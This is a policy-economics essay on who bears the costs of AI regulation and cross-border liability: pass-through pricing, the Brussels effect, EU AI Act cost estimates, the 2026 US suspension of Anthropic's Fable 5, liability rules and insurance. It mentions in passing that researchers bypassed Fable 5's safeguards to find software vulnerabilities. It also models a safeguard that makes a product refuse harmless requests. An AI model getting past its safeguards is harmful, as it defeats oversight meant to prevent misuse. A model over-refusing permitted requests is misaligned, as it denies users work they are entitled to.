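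A handful of companies make the most advanced AI models, so perfect competition may be a poor guide to their prices. A monopoly is the opposite extreme. Suppose that (100 − *p*) thousand people subscribe at an annual price of *p* dollars (linear demand), and that each subscriber costs *c* dollars a year to serve. The monopolist's profit is highest at *p* = (100 + *c*)/2, so the price rises by half of any increase in *c*. At a cost of $20 per subscriber, the monopolist charges $60 and has 40,000 subscribers. If a safety rule adds $4 to that cost, the price rises to $62 and 2,000 subscribers leave.

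A pass-through of 50 per cent sounds like an even split, but it isn't one. The remaining 38,000 subscribers pay $76,000 more a year in total, and those who leave lose about $2,000 worth of benefit, so users are $78,000 worse off. The developer's profit falls by $156,000, since it absorbs half of the new cost and also loses the profit it made on the departed subscribers. (The 50 per cent is specific to linear demand. With some other demand curves a monopolist raises its price by more than the whole cost.)

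These formulas apply only to costs that rise with the number of users. If a law required $500,000 of documentation, the monopolist's best price would still be $60, because neither demand nor the cost of serving one more subscriber would have changed. The developer would bear the full cost at first. Users might pay later if the expense drove out competitors or deterred new ones, and the remaining firms then raised prices. The 75 per cent figure therefore suits an insurance premium that grows with sales much better than an audit or a set of documents. Many AI products are free, and their developers might recover costs through tighter usage limits or more advertising. This would leave users worse off without showing up in a price index.

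Renda and colleagues expected developers to share compliance costs with the businesses that buy their systems, and thought competition would keep the sharing fair. The price a hospital pays for a certified diagnostic tool, for example, would probably include part of the cost of certification.

### The Brussels effect

When rules differ, a developer can make a separate version for the strict jurisdiction or sell the strict version everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the second outcome the Brussels effect, after the many companies that follow EU rules in countries where the EU has no authority. In the simplest case, a developer applies the strict rule everywhere if

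extra cost per user abroad × number of users abroad < cost of a separate version.

Suppose the EU requires a safeguard that costs a developer 20 cents per user, and the developer has 10 million users outside the EU. Extending the safeguard to them would cost $2 million. If building and maintaining a separate version without it would cost $5 million, the developer saves $3 million by selling the EU version worldwide. A separate version would save money only if the developer had more than 25 million users outside the EU.

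The calculation should also include lost sales. If the safeguard makes the product refuse some harmless requests, 1 per cent of the users abroad might leave. If each of those 100,000 people brought in $40 of profit, the developer would lose $4 million on top of the $2 million, and a separate version would be cheaper. For AI, this suggests that companies will apply some rules abroad much more readily than others. A developer is unlikely to train a second frontier model just to leave out one region's safety training, and it can reuse a risk assessment anywhere at almost no cost per user. But an online service can show a warning label or switch off a feature in one country with a few lines of code, so it may well follow rules about labels and features only in the countries that impose them.

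People abroad then help to pay for a rule that their own legislators never passed. At 75 per cent pass-through, the 10 million users in the example pay 15 cents more each, $1.5 million in total, and the developer bears the other $500,000. Together, the users come out $1.5 million ahead if the safeguard prevents 30 cents' worth of harm per user, but they lose $1 million if it prevents only 5 cents' worth, despite the lax rule at home. Bystanders abroad pay nothing for any protection they get. Selling a safer product in another country doesn't give people there the right to sue for compensation under EU law.

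### What the AI Act costs

Most published estimates count what companies spend on compliance. An evidence report for the UK government points out that studies limited to this spending leave out how much consumers end up paying and any disproportionate effect on small firms. The figures below therefore show who spends the money, which only partly answers who bears the cost.

The Commission's figures come from a study it paid for, by Renda and colleagues from the think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. The team listed the activities each requirement would involve, estimated the hours, multiplied them by a standard wage, and checked the results with experts and companies. Assuming a system that costs €170,000 to develop, they put the total for the five main requirements at €29,277, about 17 per cent of the development cost. The Commission's own figure is less than a quarter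 of that because it left out some of the costs.

| Step | Cost per system (€) |
|---|---|
| All five requirements | 29,277 |
| Without accuracy and robustness (10,733), which the Commission treats as normal good practice | 18,544 |
| Without human oversight (7,764), which falls on the businesses using the system | 10,780 |
| Without the third or so that developers would spend anyway | 6,000–7,000 |

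Debates about burdens on developers can easily miss the cost in the third row, which falls on the businesses that use the system. The developer spends €6,000 to €7,000 once per system, and perhaps another €3,000 to €7,500 if an outside body has to check it. Each business that uses the system may have to spend €5,000 to €8,000 on oversight every year. Over five years that comes to €25,000 to €40,000 per business, several times what the developer spent.

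The Commission estimated the EU-wide cost by multiplying its cost share by €65 billion, a high forecast of AI investment in 2025, and assuming that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems would count as high-risk. The result was €100 million to €500 million, plus about €100 million for outside checks.

The Center for Data Innovation (2021) reached a far higher figure from the same research, calculating that the Act would cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025, and a small business up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. The centre is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose funders include large technology companies. CEPS replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the centre had apparently applied the full 17 per cent to all AI investment, when most AI isn't high-risk and most developers already do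 some of what the Act requires. CEPS was defending its own study, but it seems to be right on both points. The centre had also counted whole industries, about 35 per cent of the economy by value, as high-risk. In education, for instance, the proposal covered only uses such as grading students or deciding admissions. Even if 35 per cent were correct, the Commission's method would give roughly €1 billion for 2025.

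The €400,000 figure is harder to dismiss. It apparently adds the highest set-up cost of a quality management system to one year's maintenance. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), the centre's analyst, Ben Mueller, defended including that system. Commission staff called its inclusion misleading because most companies making AI already have one. Medical device makers may already have one, but Renda and colleagues expected many firms from lightly regulated industries to need one for the first time. For those firms, the system would cost many times the Commission's figure of €6,000 to €7,000.

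Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, argued that the expense would cut an average small or medium-sized firm's profits by 40 per cent, or €400,000, assuming a turnover of €10 million and a 10 per cent margin. But Tech Monitor gives €10 million as the upper limit for a small business, and the Commission's figure for average value added implies that most are much smaller. Voss's overestimate of the average firm's size doesn't help the Commission's case, because a smaller firm would find €400,000 even harder to pay.

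Later evidence suggests that the Commission's estimate was too low in at least one respect. The Commission assumed that developers could follow harmonised standards, which are detailed technical specifications for meeting the Act's general duties, but those standards were late. In its 2025 working document, the Commission estimated that costs would be 34 per cent higher without them, or €68 million to €204 million a year across the EU, and used this to justify postponing the high-risk duties. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) also reports that missing standards and delays in appointing authorities made the burden heavier than expected. The 2021 estimate left out external lawyers' fees, which probably rise when each company has to interpret the law for itself.

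The 2025 document put the total saving from its proposed amendments to the AI Act at €297 million to €433 million a year. At least half of that is an assumed saving of €1,000 for each of 222,750 companies that would no longer have a direct duty to train staff about AI. The larger figure of up to €5 billion by 2029, in the European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025), covers a whole package of digital laws. Both the €100–500 million and the cost per system in the 2025 calculation date from 2021, before the Act had any duties for general-purpose models, so they are weak evidence of what a frontier developer spends.

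ITIF returned to the subject in September 2026 with *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, in which Nagrath (2026) argues that American companies bear a disproportionate share of the costs but doesn't estimate how large those costs are. American chatbots account for more than 95 per cent of European chatbot traffic. Of the 12 developers whose models have probably passed the EU's systemic-risk threshold, 7 are American and one is European. These figures show that American companies pay first. If prices rise, European customers will cover part of the cost, most likely those who use American chatbots. Nagrath adds that Chinese companies face no comparable burden, which is true mainly because they sell so little in Europe. A Chinese developer with OpenAI's European sales would have the same duties.

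Nagrath is more persuasive about fines, which can reach 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. Microsoft's revenue was $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, so its maximum fine would be nearly $20 billion, more than the $13 billion a year that its AI business was then bringing in. But the 7 per cent ceiling applies to banned practices. For general-purpose models the ceiling is 3 per cent, or about $8.5 billion for Microsoft. Companies that comply pay no fine, so for a cautious company the fines are mostly a reason to spend more on compliance or to keep a doubtful product out of Europe.

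### Products that arrive late or not at all

A developer leaves a jurisdiction when complying with its rules would cost more than the profit it would otherwise make there. The monopolist in the earlier example made $1.6 million a year before the new rule, so it would withdraw if a different rule imposed fixed costs of $1.7 million. Its 40,000 subscribers, who valued the product at $800,000 a year more than they paid for it, would lose that entire benefit, about ten times what the price rise cost them. The company wouldn't consider this loss in its decision, or the harm that bystanders would no longer suffer. Avoiding that harm might make the withdrawal worthwhile for everyone else.

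It is hard to tell whether this happens in practice, because companies that delay a launch rarely explain fully why. Fritz and Giardini offer several cases as early evidence that divergent AI rules are splitting the market. Meta delayed its AI tools in the EU, Apple held back AI features there and removed generative AI apps from its Chinese App Store, and OpenAI left China in 2024. Only the removal of apps from the Chinese store clearly followed from rules about AI. Fritz and Giardini attribute Apple's European decision to antitrust rules and give no cause for OpenAI's exit. Meta's delay in 2024 followed a request from Ireland's privacy regulator to stop training models on Europeans' posts.

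None of the AI Act's duties applied yet in 2024. Companies may have been anticipating them, but if Meta's and Apple's stated reasons were the real ones, identical AI safety laws in Europe and America would not have brought either product to Europe any sooner. Both companies had launched there by April 2025. Whatever its cause, the delay was a loss for users. Fritz and Giardini describe such losses as forgone innovation and competition, and don't try to measure them. A rough estimate could use what users would have been willing to pay. If 10 million Europeans would each have gained $3 a month from a product, a six-month delay cost them $180 million. That is many times the $5 million for a separate version in the earlier example, which suggests that delays could easily matter more to users than compliance costs do. But the $3 is a guess, and the value of any harm the delay prevented should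 be subtracted from the total.

### The American order of June 2026

In one case, a government's safety concern clearly took a product away from its users. In early June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version, with extra safeguards, of its more powerful model Mythos 5. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and the company switched both models off for everyone.

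Americans lost access although the order didn't apply to them. The Hindustan Times' *Why the US restricted & then restored Anthropic's most powerful AI models* explains that Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign nationals from other users in real time. A separate version for Americans would have required a way to check every user's nationality, which Anthropic couldn't have bought that evening. This follows the logic of the Brussels effect, with Washington setting the strict rule.

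Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic objected that the technique was narrow, that it had found only minor, already known flaws, and that other public models could find the same ones. If Anthropic was right, the withdrawal prevented very little harm. But Anthropic had an interest in saying this, and outsiders couldn't easily check, because the government had not published its order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) examined it.

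During the 18-day ban, Anthropic lost sales and its customers lost access to tools they had started to rely on. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the cybersecurity and technology industries, where companies use such models to find and fix security flaws. The public may therefore have both gained and lost some protection, but nobody has estimated how much.

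The department lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back in a reduced form. A new safeguard blocks the behaviour that worried officials and sends requests for it to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic admitted that this might frustrate users. People in every country got this version because of one government's concern. AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 returned only for US organisations that the federal government had approved. OpenAI had limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to government-approved customers at the administration's request, so a foreign business could lose access to a product without any formal order.

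Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future models and report malicious activity. The Commerce Secretary kept the right to reconsider if the company broke those commitments or circumstances changed, according to Deccan Herald's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. Such controls would raise everyone's compliance costs, but would let companies obey a similar order without cutting off Americans. Foreign users would then bear nearly all of the loss.

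## Liability when product, maker and victim are in different places

When a company's AI product hurts someone in another country, three things have to happen before the victim is compensated. A court has to accept the case (jurisdiction), the law it applies has to make the company liable (choice of law), and the victim has to enforce the judgment in a place where the company has assets (enforcement). If any of these fails, the victim bears the loss.

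A claimant's expected recovery shrinks at each stage of a case. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that a court accepts a claim, the claimant then has a 50 per cent chance of winning, and winners collect 40 per cent of what they win. On average the claimant recovers 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 16 per cent of the loss. For a loss of $500,000 that is $80,000, so suing is not worthwhile if the lawyers cost $100,000.

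### Which court

A victim can nearly always sue a company in its home courts, so the argument is usually about whether the victim can sue somewhere nearer. *Personal Jurisdiction and Product Liability* (Klerman, 2012) lists seven places where someone might sue a manufacturer under American law. Nobody disputes that the victim can sue in the state where the company has its headquarters, but living in a state is not enough by itself to let the victim sue there. Most disagreement is over the state where the victim bought the product from a distributor or shop.

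In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court stopped a New Jersey worker from suing a British manufacturer in New Jersey over a machine sold through an Ohio distributor. In 2021, in a case from Montana, it let accident victims sue Ford in their home states because Ford did so much business there, even though it had first sold their cars elsewhere. An AI company that bills thousands of subscribers in a state should therefore expect lawsuits there. A foreign company that posts a model online for anyone to download, without seeking customers in any particular state, could probably argue that it is more like the British manufacturer.

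In the EU, a victim can sue an EU company either where it is based or where the harm occurred. If the company is based outside the EU, each member state applies its own rules, which commonly allow a suit where the harm occurred.

### Which law

A court may apply another country's law. In the EU, the Rome II Regulation determines which country's law applies to most accidents. The general rule, in Article 4, is that the law of the country where the damage occurs applies, even if the careless act took place elsewhere. If both sides live in the same country, that country's law applies instead.

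Article 5 is a special rule for products. Unless both sides live in the same country, the court goes down a list and stops at the first country where the product was on the market:

1. the country where the victim lives;
2. the country where someone acquired the product;
3. the country where the damage occurred.

A company can fall back on its own country's law if it could not reasonably have foreseen sales of such a product in the country that the list selects. Under both articles, a court can also depart from the result when the case clearly has a closer connection with another country. (France, Spain and the Netherlands follow an older convention for product cases.)

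A Californian developer that sells to Germans should expect German law to apply. If a court decides that an AI service isn't a "product", it will use Article 4 of Rome II and usually apply the same country's law. But Rome II doesn't cover defamation or privacy, so if a chatbot falsely accuses someone of a crime, each country's own choice-of-law rules determine which law applies.

Some American states still apply the law of the place of injury, but most have moved to interest analysis, in which the court applies the law of the state with the greatest interest in the outcome. Krauss (2002), in *Product Liability and Game Theory*, gives the example of a Texan who died in New Mexico during a flying lesson. He had signed a release that would have protected Cessna, the aircraft's maker, under New Mexico law. His widow sued in Texas, where the court applied Texas law and ignored the release. It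 reasoned that Texas had an interest in compensating Texans, while New Mexico had little at stake because neither side came from there.

Such decisions may have a less principled motive. O'Hara and Ribstein (1999), in *From Politics to Efficiency in Choice of Law*, point out that state judges have reason to please local trial lawyers, who get more work when a court favours its own state's law.

The outcome is still fairly predictable in the most common kind of case. In *Choice of Law for Products Liability*, Symeonides reviewed American decisions from 1989 to 2004. When the victim lived, acquired the product and was injured in the same state, courts applied that state's law 79 per cent of the time, whichever side it favoured. The legal scholar Sedler also finds that results in accident cases are consistent in practice, whatever theory judges say they are applying. Reaching those results is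 expensive, though, and Symeonides (2008) proposed a simpler rule mainly to save courts and litigants time and money.

### Which assets

States within the US, and countries within the EU, generally have to enforce one another's judgments. Between other countries, claims often fail at the enforcement stage.

The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 is an attempt to fix this. It has applied since September 2023 and binds the EU (apart from Denmark), Britain, Ukraine and Uruguay, among others. The United States signed it in 2022 but has not ratified it. Participating countries must enforce one another's civil judgments if the case meets at least one of the listed conditions. The condition for accidents is awkward for victims of AI because the act or omission that directly caused the harm must have occurred in the country whose court gave the judgment.

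Suppose a British company trains, tests and runs a chatbot in Britain, and the chatbot's advice injures a user in France, who wins in a French court under French law. Courts haven't settled whether the company acted in France, where the advice appeared on a screen, or only in Britain. If it acted only in Britain, the Convention's accident condition doesn't help the user. A paying customer may have another route, since the Convention also covers judgments on contracts performed in the country of the court, but someone without a contract can't use it.

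The accident condition also covers only death, physical injury and damage to tangible property, so it doesn't help someone who has lost savings or data. Courts asked to enforce a judgment may refuse the part that punishes the defendant rather than compensates the victim.

Countries can do more than the Convention requires. Most American states enforce foreign money judgments without any treaty, provided the foreign court was fair and had a proper basis for hearing the case. Indonesian and Thai courts generally don't enforce foreign judgments, so the winner has to sue again there.

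### How a state can export the cost of its law

If courts mostly apply the law of the victim's state, that state can be generous to victims largely at other people's expense. Michael McConnell made this argument in *A Choice-of-Law Approach to Products-Liability Reform* (1988), and Krauss developed it. It needs five premises:

1. **Companies sell nationally and victims sue locally.** A typical case then sets a local person against an outside company. Krauss cites a count of published New Jersey product cases in which at least one defendant came from another state in 3 of 10 cases in 1940–41 and 16 of 25 in 1980–81. The numbers are small, but nobody seriously disputes the trend.
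2. **The victim's state supplies the law.** Symeonides's 79 per cent supports this.
3. **The company can't charge more in the generous state.** If it tried, residents could shop across the border and still claim under their own state's law when the product hurt them at home.
4. **Judges and legislators care more about residents than about outsiders.**
5. **Every state faces the same temptation,** so they all end up with more liability than any of them would have chosen alone.

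Suppose a company sells equally in 50 states, charges one national price and passes all its costs on to buyers. If one state changes its law and this adds $50 in damages and legal bills for each unit sold there, the national price rises by $1. Buyers in the other 49 states pay 98 per cent of the added cost. If all 50 states make the same change, the price rises by $50 everywhere.

Whether anyone loses from this depends on how much of the money reaches victims. Krauss, like Shavell's sources, estimates that no more than about half reaches claimants, so in this example victims receive $25 of the $50. The table shows the result for buyers in one state, in dollars per unit, ignoring any accidents that the law prevents.

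| | The other 49 states keep the old law | The other 49 states adopt the generous law |
|---|---|---|
| This state keeps the old law | 0 | −49 |
| This state adopts the generous law | +24 | −25 |

Adopting the generous law makes this state's buyers $24 better off, whatever the other states do. But if every state adopts it, buyers in all of them end up $25 worse off than when they started, which makes this a prisoners' dilemma. With *n* equal states, if a law costs *c* per unit and is worth *v* to the people it covers, the state that passes it benefits when *v* is more than *c/n*, here $1. The country as a whole benefits only when *v* is more than *c*, here $50.

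Generous laws can pass that second test too. If this one also prevented accidents, and its total value was $60 a unit, all 50 states would gain $10 by adopting it. The argument is a reason to distrust how states arrive at strict liability, but it doesn't show how strict the law should be.

### Can companies charge by region?

The third premise looks the weakest, and Krauss wants Congress to make it false by requiring courts to apply the law of the state where a shop first sold the product. A Virginian who bought a lawnmower in Maryland would be covered by Maryland's law and pay Maryland's price. In the 50-state example, buyers in the generous state would then pay $50 for $25 of compensation, and would presumably complain to their legislators.

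Klerman similarly proposes that victims should be able to sue in the courts of the state where they bought the product. If a distributor serves several states, the manufacturer could collect its price in two instalments, with the second due only on units that end up in a state with high liability. Klerman accepts that companies wouldn't bother with this for products that rarely hurt anyone.

Schwartz (1996), in *Considering the Proper Federal Role in American Tort Law*, doesn't think regional pricing works under existing rules. A car sold in Arizona can hit a pedestrian in California, and the manufacturer can't know in advance which state's law will govern the accident. Schwartz also thinks that regional pricing misses the main purpose of product liability, which is to make companies design safer products, and that paying damages is second best.

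### Do courts favour local victims?

Evidence for the fourth premise comes from Richard Neely, an elected judge in West Virginia. He wrote that he would go on moving money from out-of-state companies to injured locals for as long as the system let him, because it helped him sleep and get re-elected, as Tabarrok recounts for the Independent Institute. In *Blankenship v. General Motors* (1991), Neely's court announced that in cases where a car's design had made crash injuries worse, it would adopt the rule most generous to the victim whenever other states disagreed about a question. It reasoned that West Virginians already paid for other states' generosity to victims whenever they bought a car.

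Schwartz thinks Neely was posturing in the hope that the US Supreme Court would overrule him. One judge is weak evidence either way, and better evidence is available.

*The Effect of Electoral Institutions on Tort Awards* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2002) found that average awards to local victims who won against out-of-state defendants were 42 per cent higher in states where judges run for election under a party label. Helland and Tabarrok attribute about two-thirds of the gap to bias against outsiders and the rest to higher awards against businesses generally. If a court elsewhere would award $1 million, a court in one of these states might award $1.42 million, including about $280,000 because the defendant was from out of state.

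Out-of-state companies also tend to be bigger, and juries may be harder on big companies, as the same two economists acknowledge in the Cato Institute's *Exporting Tort Awards*. Comparing states with different kinds of judges partly addresses this problem. So does their other check, on federal judges, who are appointed but apply state law in these cases. Krauss reports that they found no such bias there.

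This is decent evidence that some courts favour locals, but much weaker evidence for a national race. All 50 states can export costs through a national price, and the study measures only how much more some of them do it than others. It also concerns the size of awards, while McConnell's argument is about states rewriting their rules. Schwartz notes that federal appeals courts, where at most one of the three judges lived in the state concerned, made several of the decisions that did most to expand liability, on car crashes, asbestos and vaccines. Legislatures don't fit the argument well either, since most of the product liability statutes that states passed in the mid-1970s and mid-1980s favoured manufacturers, who can lobby in states where they have no factory. Schwartz concludes that the bias exists but is "no more than a moderate problem", which seems about right.

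### States that shield their own producers

A state with a big industry can instead be tempted to protect its manufacturers from claims by outsiders. In *Rutherford v. Goodyear* (1996), a tyre fitted at a Kentucky car plant exploded and injured a man in Indiana. He was too late to sue under Indiana law, so he sued in Kentucky, which allowed more time. The court held that Kentucky had no interest in making its manufacturers liable to outsiders. It applied Indiana law, and the claim failed.

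Krauss gives this case little weight because the old place-of-injury rule would have produced the same result, and because New Jersey's courts did the opposite that same year, letting a Georgia family use New Jersey law against a New Jersey company. Schwartz adds two examples of courts that were lenient toward a local industry. Michigan, where the car makers are, adopted a cautious rule on defective designs, and New Jersey's supreme court retreated from liability for unknowable dangers when the defendant was a drug company.

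These rulings didn't help the companies much, because courts seldom apply the law of the maker's state. If they always did, the incentive in the 50-state example would reverse. A state could spare its manufacturer $50 on every unit sold nationwide, and only 2 per cent of the people who lost compensation would be its own voters. Klerman expects states would then compete for factories and head offices by weakening their laws, and calls this "forum selling".

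The most advanced AI models come from companies in a few places, chiefly California and China. If the developer's home law governed every claim, a few legislatures that want to keep those companies would decide how much compensation victims get worldwide. If the victim's law governed, the many countries with no such company would have little reason to consider what generous compensation costs developers. It isn't obvious which bias would do more damage, but under the developer's law, most victims would be unable to vote for the legislators who set their compensation.

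### Subscriptions and metered access

An AI subscription is much easier to price by region than the lawnmowers and cars Krauss was writing about, because the seller usually knows where the customer lives and the customer can't easily resell it. If a user in a strict country costs $12 a year in expected liability and one in a lax country costs $2, the seller can add $1 a month to the first bill and 17 cents to the second. It can also change the price when the customer moves or the law changes, which a car maker can't do after the sale. OpenAI already sells a cheap ChatGPT plan that it launched in India in 2025 at 399 rupees a month. That price presumably reflects incomes more than liability, but OpenAI can evidently charge different prices in different countries.

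So between countries, the cost-export argument is weaker for subscriptions than for goods, but it may still hold on a small scale between American states. If expected liability differs by 30 cents a year between Ohio and Illinois, no company will bother to set two prices, and customers outside the stricter state will pay most of the difference.

With metered access, a developer charges a business for each use of its model, and the business builds a product on that model. The developer knows where the business is but often not where the business's customers are. Suppose a million queries cost the developer $50 in expected liability if the users are in a strict country and nothing if they are elsewhere, and a tenth of all queries come from the strict country. A developer that can't tell which queries those are has to add $5 per million queries to every business's price to cover the liability.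 If the businesses pass this charge on, users elsewhere cover 90 per cent of the strict country's liability.

The developer could fix this by contract. Klerman suggests that component makers can ask the final product's maker for a price adjustment, or forbid it from selling in places with troublesome laws. An AI developer could do the same by making its business customers report where their users are and charging accordingly, or by making them cover any damages it has to pay. None of this is possible with a free download, because there is no price to adjust.

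Developers can also try to choose the court and governing law themselves, by naming them in the terms of service that subscribers have to accept. O'Hara and Ribstein favour enforcing such choices because they let people escape bad laws, though they admit that people can escape good ones the same way. Klerman objects that customers can't judge what they are agreeing to, when very few law professors could say whether Ohio or Colorado treats injured consumers better. A study that Klerman cites found such clauses in only 28 per cent of contracts for online products, nearly always naming the seller's home state. In the EU these clauses are of limited use against consumers, who keep the mandatory protections of their own country's law.

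### Victims who bought nothing

No contract can bind a stranger to the developer's choice of law, so Krauss makes an exception to the place-of-sale rule. If a neighbour's lawnmower, bought cheaply in Pennsylvania, throws a stone that hits a child in New Jersey, Krauss would apply New Jersey law because the child never agreed to anything and didn't benefit from the low price.

Krauss considers this a minor exception because strangers bring very few product claims. With AI, they could bring many more. When a fraudster uses a chatbot to write convincing messages, or a criminal uses a coding model to break into a hospital's computers, the victims are usually not the developer's customers. Regional pricing fails here even for subscriptions. A subscriber in Texas might defraud a pensioner in Portugal, and the developer could not tell from the Texan's billing address that it should charge for Portuguese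 liability, so all subscribers end up paying a little towards it.

This again exports costs, which gives Portugal a strong reason to be generous to its pensioners. But the alternative is worse for the pensioner, who never chose the product. Klerman thinks the case against letting companies choose the law is stronger when the victim is a stranger than when the victim is a customer, because even a perfectly informed customer won't pay extra for a law that protects somebody else.

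Article 5 of Rome II can also deprive bystanders of the protection of their own country's law, because its list excludes any country where the product was not on the market. Suppose a developer blocks its service throughout the EU, and a subscriber in Brazil uses it to attack a hospital in Portugal. If the service counts as a product, the court must move past Portugal to the second step on the list, the country where the product was acquired. Brazilian law would then govern the hospital's claim, unless the court found that the case was clearly more closely connected with Portugal. A developer might therefore escape a strict country's liability rules by withdrawing from its market, even if the product does damage there.

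### A medical chatbot

An Indonesian company downloads an American developer's open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can copy and run. It trains the model further on medical texts and sells a chatbot that assesses symptoms. In 2027 a patient describes chest pain and the chatbot attributes it to indigestion, an error that reasonable care would have prevented. The patient stays at home and has a severe heart attack, losing $300,000 in care costs and $200,000 in earnings. The Indonesian company has no insurance and only $200,000 in assets, including $50,000 that a European app store owes it. The American developer could easily pay the full $500,000.

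Suppose first that the patient lives in Germany, where the company sells the chatbot. A German court can hear the case, and it applies German law under Article 5. The Product Liability Directive makes the company strictly liable, and the patient wins $500,000. The patient seizes the $50,000 from the app store. The company's other $150,000 is in Indonesia, where the patient cannot collect it without a second lawsuit.

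The developer has plenty of assets in Europe, but the Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It is unclear whether the exemption covers a large company that gives away a model, perhaps to attract customers to its other products. The other $450,000 depends on the answer. The table below assumes the exemption applies.

If the patient is in Jakarta instead, they can sue the company at home under Indonesian law, which generally requires fault. Suppose the court finds that the people who tested the chatbot were careless and awards $500,000. The patient doesn't need to enforce the judgment abroad, so they collect everything the company owns, $200,000, and the company goes bankrupt. If the patient also won a judgment against the developer in Indonesia, an American court would probably not enforce it, because it would ask what the developer had done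 in Indonesia beyond putting a file on the internet.

The same patient could instead sue the developer in California. The court has jurisdiction, but it can decline the case if an Indonesian court would be more convenient, and American judges give a foreigner's choice of court less weight than a local's. If it keeps the case, it might follow the Kentucky example and apply Indonesian law, or follow New Jersey's and apply Californian law. Under Californian law, the developer would argue that a model isn't a product, and that the developer supplied only a sound component which somebody else turned into a medical device. If the patient wins, the developer pays $500,000.

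| Patient and defendant | Law | Indonesian company pays | US developer pays | Patient and public bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German patient sues the company in Germany | German, strict liability | $50,000 | 0 | $450,000 |
| Indonesian patient sues the company in Indonesia | Indonesian, fault | $200,000 | 0 | $300,000 |
| Indonesian patient sues the developer in California and wins | Californian, strict liability | 0 | $500,000 | 0 |

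All three rows leave out legal fees. The law favours the German patient much more than the patient in Jakarta, but the German patient collects a quarter as much because the company's money is in another country. The victim gets full compensation only in the third row, which is also the least likely outcome. If it had a 10 per cent chance, it would be worth $50,000 on average, and a lawyer working for a third of the winnings could expect less than $17,000 for what might be years of work.

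Because the model is free, the developer can't recover its $500,000 by raising the price. It could charge customers of its other products more, or stop releasing models for download. If it stopped, the next Indonesian company would have to pay for access or do without.

Where the patient lives affects how the unpaid loss is split between the patient and the public. German public health insurance would cover most of the $300,000 for care, so the people who contribute to that insurance would bear most of the German patient's unpaid loss. The patient would bear much of the lost income. In a country with less public coverage, the family would bear more of the loss.

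The German result would have been different if the Indonesian company had followed EU law on medical devices, which requires a foreign manufacturer to appoint a representative in the EU. The patient could then have sued the representative for the full amount. Victims are therefore worst off when a foreign seller has also ignored the safety rules, and those sellers are probably the most likely to hurt someone. Some industries have international funds that pay victims when nobody else can, but AI has none.

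## How insurers respond to different rules

The Indonesian company in the last example had no insurance. If it had applied, an insurer would have had to guess where its users might get hurt, which law a court would apply and how much the victims would collect. Insurers base premiums on guesses like these, so differences between laws lead to different premiums.

### From a law to a premium

A liability premium has to cover the damages and defense costs the insurer expects to pay, the risk that those estimates are wrong, and the insurer's expenses and profit margin.

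Suppose many similar shops use an AI system to advise customers. Under strict liability, 2 shops in 100 face a claim each year and 80 per cent of claimants win. Under negligence, only 1 in 100 faces a claim and 30 per cent of claimants win, because carelessness is hard to prove and many injured people don't try. A successful claim costs $200,000 under either rule. Defending a claim costs $40,000 under strict liability and $90,000 under negligence, where lawyers also argue about what the shop should have done. The insurer adds 50 per cent for uncertainty in the strict liability jurisdiction, because its statute is new and no court has interpreted it, and 20 per cent in the negligence jurisdiction. Expenses and margin take a quarter of each premium.

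| $ a year per shop | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Expected damages | 3,200 | 600 |
| Expected defence costs | 800 | 900 |
| Charge for uncertainty | 2,000 | 300 |
| Expenses and margin | 2,000 | 600 |
| Premium | 8,000 | 2,400 |

Victims receive more than five times as much under strict liability as under negligence, for a premium a little over three times as high. Under negligence, more of the premium goes to defence lawyers than to victims. Once courts have settled what the strict liability statute means, the uncertainty charge there might also fall to 20 per cent, which would cut the premium by $1,600 to $6,400. Businesses pay that extra $1,600 because the law is new, and they will keep paying it if the legislature keeps amending the statute.

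Few insurers price AI this carefully. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report by the think tank CSIS, cites the reinsurance broker Lockton Re, which said in February 2026 that general liability insurers don't model or price AI risks at all. Premiums also follow claims, which so far look quite different from the recorded harm. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) describes two databases examined by RAND, a research organisation. In one, 150 of 249 lawsuits over generative AI concerned intellectual property or how developers trained their models. In the other, 599 of 713 incidents involved misinformation or deepfakes. If people hurt by deepfakes rarely sue, liability premiums won't reflect their losses, and the victims will continue to bear them.

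An insurer can also avoid pricing a foreign law by limiting where the policy applies. The standard American general liability policy covers some injuries abroad, such as those from products sold in the United States, but only if a court in the United States, its territories or Canada decides the claim, or the insurer agrees to a settlement. So if a German user sues an American company in a German court and wins damages under the new Product Liability Directive, the company may have to pay the damages itself unless it has bought separate international cover. European policies often exclude claims brought in the United States.

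### When the insurer loses its own money

Suppose an insurer has sold 1,000 of the $2,400 policies when the jurisdiction's highest court rules that AI advice is a product, so strict liability applies even to past injuries. RAND calls this kind of event a legal shock. The ruling raises expected claims and defence costs from $1.5 million to $4 million. Premiums left $1.8 million for these costs, so the insurer must take the other $2.2 million from its margin and capital.

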